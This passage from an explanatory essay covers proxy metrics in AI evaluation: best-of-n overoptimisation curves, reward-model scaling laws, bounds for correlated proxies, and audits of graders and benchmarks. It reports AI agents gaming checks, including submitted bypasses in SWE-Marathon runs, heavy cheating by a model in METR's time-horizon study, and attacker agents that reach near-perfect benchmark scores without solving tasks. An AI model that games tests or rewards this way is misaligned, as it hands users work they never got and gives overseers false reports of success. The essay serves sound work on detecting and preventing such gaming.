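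Prentice foresaw this problem when he tied his definition to the treatments that a trial compares. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is probably a poor one when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a test suite may be a good proxy while engineers improve how a coding model searches a codebase, but may become a poor one once they reward the model for passing tests.

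A surrogate can also weaken when only the surroundings change. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease gets worse once predicted survival almost perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 in 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new, effective treatments that patients could take after their disease had worsened. A proxy for an AI product faces the same risk when users learn to check the product's answers, or when another tool starts to correct its mistakes. Zito and colleagues recalculate their proxy every five to six months partly for this reason.

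A team can test whether a proxy is likely to hold for new kinds of change by sorting past experiments into groups, such as new models, new prompts and new interfaces. It can leave out one group, estimate the relationship between proxy and outcome from the rest, and check how well that relationship predicts the results in the group it left out. If the relationship estimated from model and prompt changes fails to predict the effects of interface changes, the team has little reason to trust the proxy on the next unfamiliar change. The team can also deliberately make the product worse for a small group of users and see whether the proxy falls, though Zito and colleagues note that such experiments are hard to run at scale.

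Neither check covers changes that nobody has tried. The correlation found in past experiments can also weaken when the team selects harder for the proxy than it did then. The team therefore has to measure the outcome directly for the first few changes of a new kind, in experiments large enough to detect a loss that would matter to users.

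## Measuring what happens when the proxy is pushed

Before a team commits to a release or a training run, it can increase selection pressure in measured steps to see how the proxy behaves. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs for the same request and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n applies more pressure.

### The best-of-n curve

The procedure has five steps.

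1. Collect a few hundred requests that resemble real use, and draw N outputs for each from the current version, for example N = 64.
2. Score every output with the proxy, and rank the outputs for each request from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Measure the outcome for every output, including the low-ranked ones, without telling the people who judge it what the scores were.
4. For each n up to N, calculate the expected outcome of the output that best-of-n would keep, and average the results over all requests.
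5. Plot the outcome against n, with the average score beside it.

Step 4 needs no new samples for each n. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives an estimator that uses every possible set of n outputs from the N available. Number the outputs for one request from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). Output i wins a set only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so its weight is

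C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the sum of the outcomes multiplied by these weights. Suppose four outputs, in rising order of score, have outcomes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4.

| n | Weights, from lowest score to highest | Expected outcome | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.475 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
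| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The expected score rises with every step, but the outcome peaks at n = 2 and ends lower than it began. The last figure depends on a single output. The top-ranked output always has a weight of n/N, so a team should draw several times as many outputs as the largest n it wants to study. Outputs with tied scores should each get the average outcome of their group.

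The last column measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the original one. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats. OpenAI explains it by comparison with a simpler rule. If someone redraws until an output falls into a chosen group, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the group's probability, so insisting on the top 1/n of outputs costs log n. Best-of-n is slightly less strict, hence the subtraction. The divergence grows slowly, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

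This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. It is accurate when the same output rarely comes up twice, but can be far too high when there are few distinct outputs. In the paper's example, a system produces either a good output or a bad one, with equal probability. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.2 at n = 64.

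A pass/fail proxy has the same limit. If half of all outputs pass the tests and the team picks at random among those that pass, selection can only remove the failures. The curve then goes flat because the proxy doesn't distinguish between passing outputs. It would stay flat even if a third of them were false passes.

### The 2022 curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, made this kind of measurement systematic in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning,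 and recorded the gold model's score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold score, these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that builds up later, and both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or n ≈ 150, and loses the whole gain at n ≈ 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up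 to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which developers commonly use to limit overoptimisation by lowering a system's reward as it moves away from its original version. In their experiments, the penalty did no more than stopping training early would. At a given distance from the original version, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

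The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the experiments don't measure any gap between its scores and what users want. The proxies may also miss the same flaws as the gold model because they have the same architecture. Both problems would make the real decline start earlier or be larger than the curves show.

### Do the curves hold for current models and judges?

The general pattern has held up better than the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well. The outcome measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers, so the results again depended on a model's judgement.

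The largest recent study of the question changes what the curve depends on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. This fitted the data closely (R² of 97% to 99%), under both best-of-n and a second optimisation method. More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, and beyond that point only more data can help. Data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by about 41%.

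In the proof, the gain has a ceiling because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Even choosing the best of 2M normally distributed values gains only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. This ceiling applies to every method that uses the data, but optimizing a particular proxy can do worse and make quality decline. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which is a strong simplification.

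A team that uses a current model as a judge may never improve its answers enough to reach the point where further optimization makes them worse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 and choose the best. Across all answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. But choosing by score captured only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice.

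The overall correlation was misleading because some prompts get poor answers from every model. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Best-of-n chooses only among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27, so agreement about which prompts are hard does not help it. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied.

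In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better captured 61% of the possible gain, compared with 21% when the judge scored each answer alone. Both figures were higher because 500 of the pairs were easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer. Landesberg also reports that comparing answers did not always do better than scoring them alone when there were four candidates. The study stops at n = 4, so it shows a weak start to the curve but not where any peak would be.

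Peaks still occur in current systems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured candidate actions with overly optimistic predicted scores as N grew. With N = 75, choosing candidates at random, with better-scoring ones more likely to be picked, reduced the problem modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

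Not every imperfect proxy produces a peak in the true outcome. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns, drawn from earlier work: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the expected outcome has at most one peak under best-of-n and two related methods. This makes a peak easier to locate, but finding it still requires measuring the true outcome.

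It is unclear how model size affects overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this two-size comparison as the evidence on the point, alongside a later result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under direct training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes from work on judges that write out their reasoning that better reasoning does not necessarily make them harder to exploit. A team therefore has to measure the curve for its own combination of system and proxy.

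### When selection shrinks the gain and when it reverses it

A constant error does not affect selection because it leaves the ranking unchanged. If errors vary, their effect depends on how common very large ones are. In the earlier model, the score is quality plus an independent error. Here, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the average quality of outputs with a very high score u under three kinds of error.

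| Error | Average quality at a high score u | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 1 | u/2 | Quality keeps rising, half as fast as the score |
| Exponential tails, where large errors of size x have a frequency proportional to e^(−x/s) | about 1/s | Quality levels off |
| Power-law tails, where large errors of size x have a frequency proportional to x^(−k−1) | about (k + 1)/u | Quality falls back towards the average |

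When errors are normally distributed, an output needs both high quality and a lucky error to score at the top, so selecting for high scores also selects for quality. If the errors instead follow a power law, the top-scoring outputs have huge errors but only average quality, because the errors are independent of quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the first and last cases. If the error is independent of quality and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, raising the score threshold for selection increases quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the gain in quality falls back to zero as the threshold rises. They also show that a KL penalty does not prevent this failure, because an optimised system can produce outputs with huge errors so rarely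 that the divergence stays tiny, yet often enough to make its average score arbitrarily high.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On answers from a language model, the larger one's scores looked approximately normal, which suggests that its errors have light tails too. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only sequences with modest scores, and the language model would almost never write them. These results make sudden jumps less of a concern in those two models, but they are weak evidence about a pass rate or a resolution count, where a logging fault can produce an error of any size. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

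Errors that are independent of quality can cancel the gain from optimizing a proxy, however heavy their tails, but they cannot push the outcome below its starting level. That happens only when high-scoring outputs are worse than average, which requires the error to be related to quality. Gao and colleagues reason similarly about their own curves. Independent normal noise could never make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, in which the proxy leaves the range where it was reliable.

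A curved relationship between score and value is enough to make a proxy fail under strong selection. Suppose a standardised score s mostly reflects how long an answer is, and its value to the user is s − s²/4, so that longer answers help up to s = 2 and then become tiresome. Over the normal range of answers, the score and the value have a correlation of 0.94. Best-of-4 selects answers with an average s of 1.0, best-of-16 reaches 1.8, and best-of-1,000 reaches 3.2, where extra length does harm. Neither the correlation nor a best-of-4 test would reveal that harm.

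### Correlated proxies and a guaranteed gain

A team may still want to know how much selection is safe when it has measured only a correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) answer this in *Correlated Proxies*. Their definition of reward hacking is less strict than the one behind Theorem 1 and compares a system with a base policy, such as the current version of the product. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

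To derive the bound, we first rescale the score and the outcome so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. We call the rescaled score P and the rescaled outcome O, and let r be their correlation.

1. Define the leftover e = P − rO. Under the base policy its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Let w be how many times more often the new policy produces an output than the base policy does. The new policy's average of e is then the base policy's average of w × e. Because e averages 0 under the base policy, this equals the base average of (w − 1) × e.
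3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the base average of (w − 1)².
4. The new policy's average of e is also the gain in the score minus r times the gain in the outcome. Rearranging gives

outcome gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations.

The score gain is the benefit the team can see, and the square root term allows for problems it may have missed. This allowance grows as the correlation weakens and as the new policy moves further from the old one.

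If a team keeps the top fraction q of outputs, w is 1/q for those and 0 for the rest, so χ² = 1/q − 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the top half has an average score of 0.798 and χ² = 1, so the guaranteed gain is (0.798 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.25. The top tenth has an average score of 1.755 and χ² = 9, which gives (1.755 − 1.8)/0.8 ≈ −0.06, so no gain is guaranteed.

| Outputs kept | Score gain | Guaranteed outcome gain | Outcome gain if score and outcome are jointly normal |
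|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

The guarantee is a worst case, not a forecast. In the last column, where the two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, keeping the top tenth gains 1.40 standard deviations. The same correlation is also compatible with a small loss, and the team cannot tell from the correlation alone which case it is in.

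For best-of-n, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With the same correlation and normal scores, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.45 when n is 5 or 6 and disappears when n exceeds 21. The correlation must be measured among outputs for the same request. At the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg found, the formula would already guarantee no gain at n = 4 for a normally distributed score, although the judge in that study did achieve a small gain.

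The bound also requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes did, because a correlation measured on the base policy gives no information about behaviour it never showed. Best-of-n always meets this condition because it chooses from the base policy's outputs. For an agent that takes many steps, w has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, because small differences at each step can add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

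They tested these ideas in five simulated tasks, including traffic control, where average speed was the proxy for short journeys. Unrestricted training raised average speed by having the automated cars block the motorway entrances, so the cars behind them never arrived. In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training made the true reward worse than it was under that policy. When the researchers penalised the trained policy for reaching different situations from the base policy, training improved on the base policy in all four tasks where they tried this. When they followed the usual practice of penalising only differences in individual actions, training failed to improve the true reward in the diabetes task.

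### Why a low average error is not enough

Teams often validate a learned reward or judging model by its average error on ordinary outputs. Even if that error is arbitrarily small, a policy optimised against the model can be useless, because optimisation does not sample ordinary outputs.

In a hypothetical system, output quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy gives the exact quality of 999 outputs in every 1,000. The remaining output is worthless but gets the top score of 1, perhaps because it is an empty file that crashes the checker, which records the crash as a perfect result. The proxy's average error is 0.001, and its correlation with quality is 0.994.

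| n | Chance of keeping a worthless output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

A team that stops at n = 16 sees a nearly perfect proxy. If the team instead keeps only the top thousandth of all outputs, every output it keeps is worthless, a loss of 1.73 standard deviations. That is the largest loss the bound from the previous section allows, so the worst case can happen. Training can cause the same loss by teaching the system to produce the empty file every time.

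Collecting more data of the ordinary kind does not solve the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on a reward estimated from comparisons can fail even when the estimate converges on the true reward. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour. The pessimistic estimate lowers the reward where data are sparse, so training no longer favours outputs that look good only because nobody has checked anything like them.

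*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends much more on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses than on its average accuracy. The empty file shows that an audit limited to high-quality responses is too narrow. A proxy can rank all the excellent outputs correctly and still fail by placing one bad output among them, so the team needs to check everything that scores highly, whatever its quality.

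That check can take little effort. If the team examines 300 outputs at random, it has only a 26% chance of seeing even one empty file, but it should find about 20 if it scores 20,000 outputs and examines the 300 with the highest scores. The repair may take little effort too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that a hand-written reward can produce very poor behaviour even when correcting it in a few places would restore the best behaviour.

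### What the curve permits

The outcome curve needs error bars before anyone acts on it. Outputs for the same prompt resemble each other, so Landesberg estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling prompts together with all their outputs, and a team can do the same. With 200 prompts and a yes-or-no outcome, the error on a single point can easily be three percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide a peak or produce a false one.

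If the outcome is still rising at the largest n tested, the team can use best-of-n up to that n, for the same version of the system and similar requests. The curve does not justify using a larger n, as the empty file example shows, or training on the proxy. The evidence is weaker if the outcome measure is another model. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to predict which answers people would prefer. It found the predictions good up to n = 64, but expected them to become too favourable at larger n because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

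A curve that is flat from n = 1 means that the proxy cannot pick out better outputs for the same request. Choosing by its score then uses computing time without improving the results, so the team should stop, or try pairwise comparisons if ties are the cause. The proxy may still be able to compare average quality across many requests. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a revised prompt raised the measured agreement of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected vocabulary, but the system did not get better at finding defects. A curve that rises and then levels off supports selection up to the point where it levels off.

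If the outcome peaks and then falls as n grows, the team can select with an n below the peak. It should choose that n on one set of requests and confirm the gain on another, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. It should repeat the measurement whenever the model, the proxy or the mix of requests changes. If the outcome falls from the start, the proxy scores worse outputs higher, so no amount of selection is safe.

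Even if the curve rises under best-of-n sampling, training can push the system further than the curve shows. Best-of-n can only choose among outputs the system already produces, and its divergence from the original system grows with the logarithm of n. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per request to reach the same divergence.

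Suppose that once in a million attempts, a coding system produces a trick that fools the tests. With n = 64 attempts per request, the trick would appear in about one request in 16,000, and a study of a few hundred requests would almost certainly miss it. But during training the system makes millions of attempts. Each time the trick succeeds, training makes it more likely, and the system may eventually use it for every request.

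However, two methods can produce the same divergence while putting different amounts of pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same score, partly because training also changes the system in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. A team can therefore use the proxy score to see how far its evidence extends. If best-of-64 reaches an average proxy score of 82 and the trained system scores 90, the best-of-n curve does not cover the last eight points. The team then has to measure the outcome on the trained system at several stages of the run and stop training when the outcome stops rising.

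## Checking whether the score can be earned without the work

A best-of-n study will almost certainly miss a trick that appears once in a million attempts, so a team also has to audit the check, which may be a test suite, a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) or a judging model. The team can run the check on work of known quality to find out what it accepts before any system has learned to exploit it.

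### Baselines that do no useful work

The easiest audit is to submit something worthless, such as an empty answer, the unchanged starting files or the same reply to every request. If this earns any credit, some of the score can be earned without doing the work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports such a test on τ-bench, in which AI agents handle customers' requests for an airline and a shop. An agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, so the correct final state of the company's records is the same as the starting state.

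Suppose another agent scores 60% on the airline tasks. If it passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes, which is 38 in every hundred, it has solved only 22 of the other 62, or 35%. It may also have handled those 38 properly, by looking up the booking and explaining the refusal, but the team can't tell that from the score. The team can report those tasks separately, or add a requirement that only real work would meet, such as a correct explanation to the customer.

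Language models used as judges can have the same weakness. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that a program giving the same reply to every question could earn top win rates on popular benchmarks that use such judges.

A company's staff can pose as customers with known problems and talk to a bot that answers every message with "Thank you for contacting us", since the company can't try such a bot on real customers. Under the closure rate from the support example, everyone who gives up would count as a success.

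Some benchmark designers make these baselines a condition for including a task. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each. It includes a task only if a do-nothing agent fails it and a human-written reference solution passes. The second condition matters because a check that rejects everything would also fail the do-nothing agent.

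Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, set 26 engineering tasks that have no pass mark. They verify that missing work gets the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline score, b. They then convert each raw score r to

(r − b) / (c − b),

where c is an estimate of the best attainable score, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. An agent that hands back the starting files therefore gets 0%.

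A finer version of the method damages good work in known ways and checks whether the grader rejects it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) altered the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by rescaling values or shuffling rows, and ran the 780 altered copies through the real graders. For 35 tasks, the grader rejected every clearly wrong output. Four other graders accepted errors larger than their stated precision, and one accepted an output missing essential values. Rajan also had AI agents look for shortcuts in these tasks, but the agents found none of these five weaknesses. Someone looking for a shortcut has little reason to submit a nearly correct answer, so a team needs both kinds of test.

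### Pairs that differ only in style

Judging models need a further check, because they can reward how an answer is written. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that judges favour long, fluent and confident answers, and answers written by the judging model itself.

A team can measure how much length, confidence or layout affects its own judge's scores by taking 100 answers and writing a second version of each that changes only one of these features. A person should confirm that the content is the same. Suppose the longer versions score 6 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√100 = 2, so lengthening an answer this much probably adds between 2 and 10 points on average. If a new release scores 5 points higher and its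 answers are longer by a similar amount, length alone could explain the gain. The team could then shorten the new answers without removing content and score them again.

A second set of pairs should keep the style fixed and change the substance, for example by replacing a correct refund deadline with a wrong one. If the error lowers an answer's score by 4 points and extra length raises it by 6, a long wrong answer will on average score higher than a short correct one.

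If the judge compares two answers, the team should show it each pair in both orders, since the position of an answer can also affect the verdict. An unbiased judge would pick the longer of two versions with the same content about half the time. If the judge picked the longer one in 65 of 100 pairs, that would be strong evidence of a bias toward length.

Headings can make a long answer easier to use, so a difference in the judge's scores isn't always a fault. The team should ask a few users which version of each pair helped them more, and treat the difference as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the users' preference.

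### The false-pass rate

Artificial examples show what a check might accept. To find out how often it accepts bad work in practice, a team has to compare its verdicts with the outcome. The false-pass rate is the share of real failures that the check passes:

false-pass rate = false passes / all real failures.

This is the f in the earlier formula for the pass rate. Quinn and colleagues measured it for two rubrics on 62 τ-bench runs, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed. They started with a generic rubric and used a small language model as the judge. They then showed a model the cases the judge had got wrong, together with the true results, and had it rewrite the rubric. The 62 runs came from tasks not used in the rewriting.

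| | Generic rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that passed | 2 | 2 |
| Real successes that the judge rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Real failures that passed (false passes) | 9 | 6 |
| Real failures that the judge rejected | 43 | 46 |
| False-pass rate | 9/52 = 17% | 6/52 = 12% |
| Share of passes that were false | 9/11 = 82% | 6/8 = 75% |

The last two rows count the same false passes but divide them by different totals. Under the rewritten rubric, the judge passed 12% of the failed runs, and these made up three quarters of all the runs it passed. Real successes were rare, so even this small share of the failures outnumbered the successes that the judge recognised.

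Quinn and colleagues say the judge made this error about half as often with the rewritten rubric, but the count fell by only a third, from nine to six. The difference is three runs and could easily be chance (p = 0.25). On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, the judge passed 22 of 47 failures with the rewritten rubric and 23 with the generic one.

They also argue that false passes matter more than false rejections, because a false pass can let a broken agent reach users while a wrongly rejected success only requires a retry. That is reasonable for a release decision, but a judge that rejects everything has a false-pass rate of zero. The judge passed only 2 of the 10 successes under either rubric. If the true success rate rose from 16% to 50%, the pass rate under the rewritten rubric would rise only from 13% to 16%. A team would hardly notice the improvement, so it should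 report the share of real successes that pass alongside the false-pass rate.

Most teams don't know the true result of every case, so they have to ask experts to re-grade a random sample of passes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases pass, and experts find that 12 of 100 sampled passes are failures. Then about 72 of the 600 passes are false, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 119. If all 400 rejected cases are real failures, the false-pass rate is 72/472, or 15%. The experts should re-grade some rejected cases too, to check that assumption and so that they can't tell that a case passed just because they were given it. They should also grade some cases known to be good, because experts can be strict, as the maintainers in METR's merge study were with patches that their projects had already merged.

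### Reading the records of high-scoring runs

An expert who sees only the finished work may miss how a system produced it. For an AI agent, the record of a run lists its commands, the files it changed and often its written reasoning. A reviewer can use this record to judge whether the agent's actions served the request or were aimed at the grader. As in the empty-file example, the highest-scoring runs are the best place to start, but only a random sample shows how common it is overall for agents to target the grader.

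Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 runs in their main experiment, which covered 13 combinations of model and agent software. A language model read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an attempt to cheat, and 0.85 marked a deliberate bypass of the check in the submitted work. They found an attempt in 13.8% of runs. In 132 runs (10.2%), the submitted work deliberately bypassed the check, but none of these runs earned a reward.

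The zero is encouraging, but it covers only the cheating they detected. Their audit relies on traces in the record or alarms in the grader, so a bypass that left no trace and set off no alarm would be missing from the 132 and could have earned a reward. They acknowledge that this makes their rates lower bounds. Even if they had detected every attempt, zero successes in 132 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

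Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 of their runs, eight per task from each of 14 models. Language models read every record, and the researchers checked by hand every case the models flagged. Only 38 runs (1.3%) contained an attempt to raise the score without doing the engineering work. Eight of these had earned some reward, which the researchers set to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the rankings did not change.

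The 13.8% and 1.3% rates can't be compared directly because the two groups tested different models on different tasks and defined an attempt differently. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, with 200 runs each. A team that changes its model should therefore repeat the audit, even if the check and the tasks stay the same.

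### What two audits of existing checks found

An audit can also use an AI system as the attacker. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack, a tool they built, on ten well-known agent benchmarks. A coding agent first works out how a benchmark produces its scores, then searches for eight common kinds of flaw, such as poor separation between the agent being tested and the grader. Finally, it tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. It must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

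BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score unreliable. Some flaws can't be exploited on their own and only make others worse.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack on them again. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones on most of the benchmarks. A single round of repairs cut the share of gameable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the agent being tested well away from the grader. Up to three rounds cut that share from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and on two of them BenchJack could no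 longer find any gameable tasks. The researchers concluded that lasting repairs to the other benchmarks would require a new design.

These results show how much cheating the benchmarks permit, not how much has happened. Rajan measured both for the kind of coding tasks developers use for training, where a faulty check is more harmful because the system learns from every reward. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the first part of the study asked an AI attacker to write wrong patches that pass the tests. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the project's real fix to see whether they behaved differently.

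With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks had at least one patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8% on the same tests, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The attacker also saw part of the real fix, and without it the newer model's figure fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. If only differences in situations that the task describes count, the figures with part of the real fix visible are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

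For the second part, Rajan examined 873 ordinary runs that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of an open coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix in a situation the task described. A reviewing model judged most of these differences harmless or unclear and called 6.9% of all the runs wrong fixes. Combining its verdicts with a second model's gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of these cases, so the 6.9% figure depends on a model's judgment, although that model judged only differences that running the code had already revealed.

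The false-pass rate an audit finds can depend heavily on how it defines a false pass. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) and calls this a lower bound. TestJack, a different auditing tool, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and runs, and Rajan counted a patch only if it violated a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong. Reports that quote a false-pass rate should therefore include the definition used.

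Repairs to an evaluation also need checking. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one experiment, a judging model rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A new test is ready once the team has run it and seen it pass a good solution and fail a bad one.

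### How to count runs that gamed the check

Once an audit has found gaming, the team has to decide how to score the affected runs. In OWE-Bench the decision hardly mattered, because it affected only eight of 2,912 runs. METR (2026) faced a much harder case in June, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to R&D World, METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

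| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs.

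Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures what the model achieved legitimately, but may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the score that someone would report without an audit. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining runs are representative. In this case they were not, because excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a time horizon this large.

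For a release decision, a product team should normally count a gamed run as a failure, because the user didn't get the work. If the team wants to know what the system is capable of, it should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. It should choose how to score gamed runs before seeing the results, and report how much the score would change under the other scoring rules. If the choice of rule would change the decision, the score alone isn't enough to decide.

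### The objection that these flaws are bugs

A developer could object that loopholes in a grader are just software bugs, and that fixing them makes the proxy sound again.

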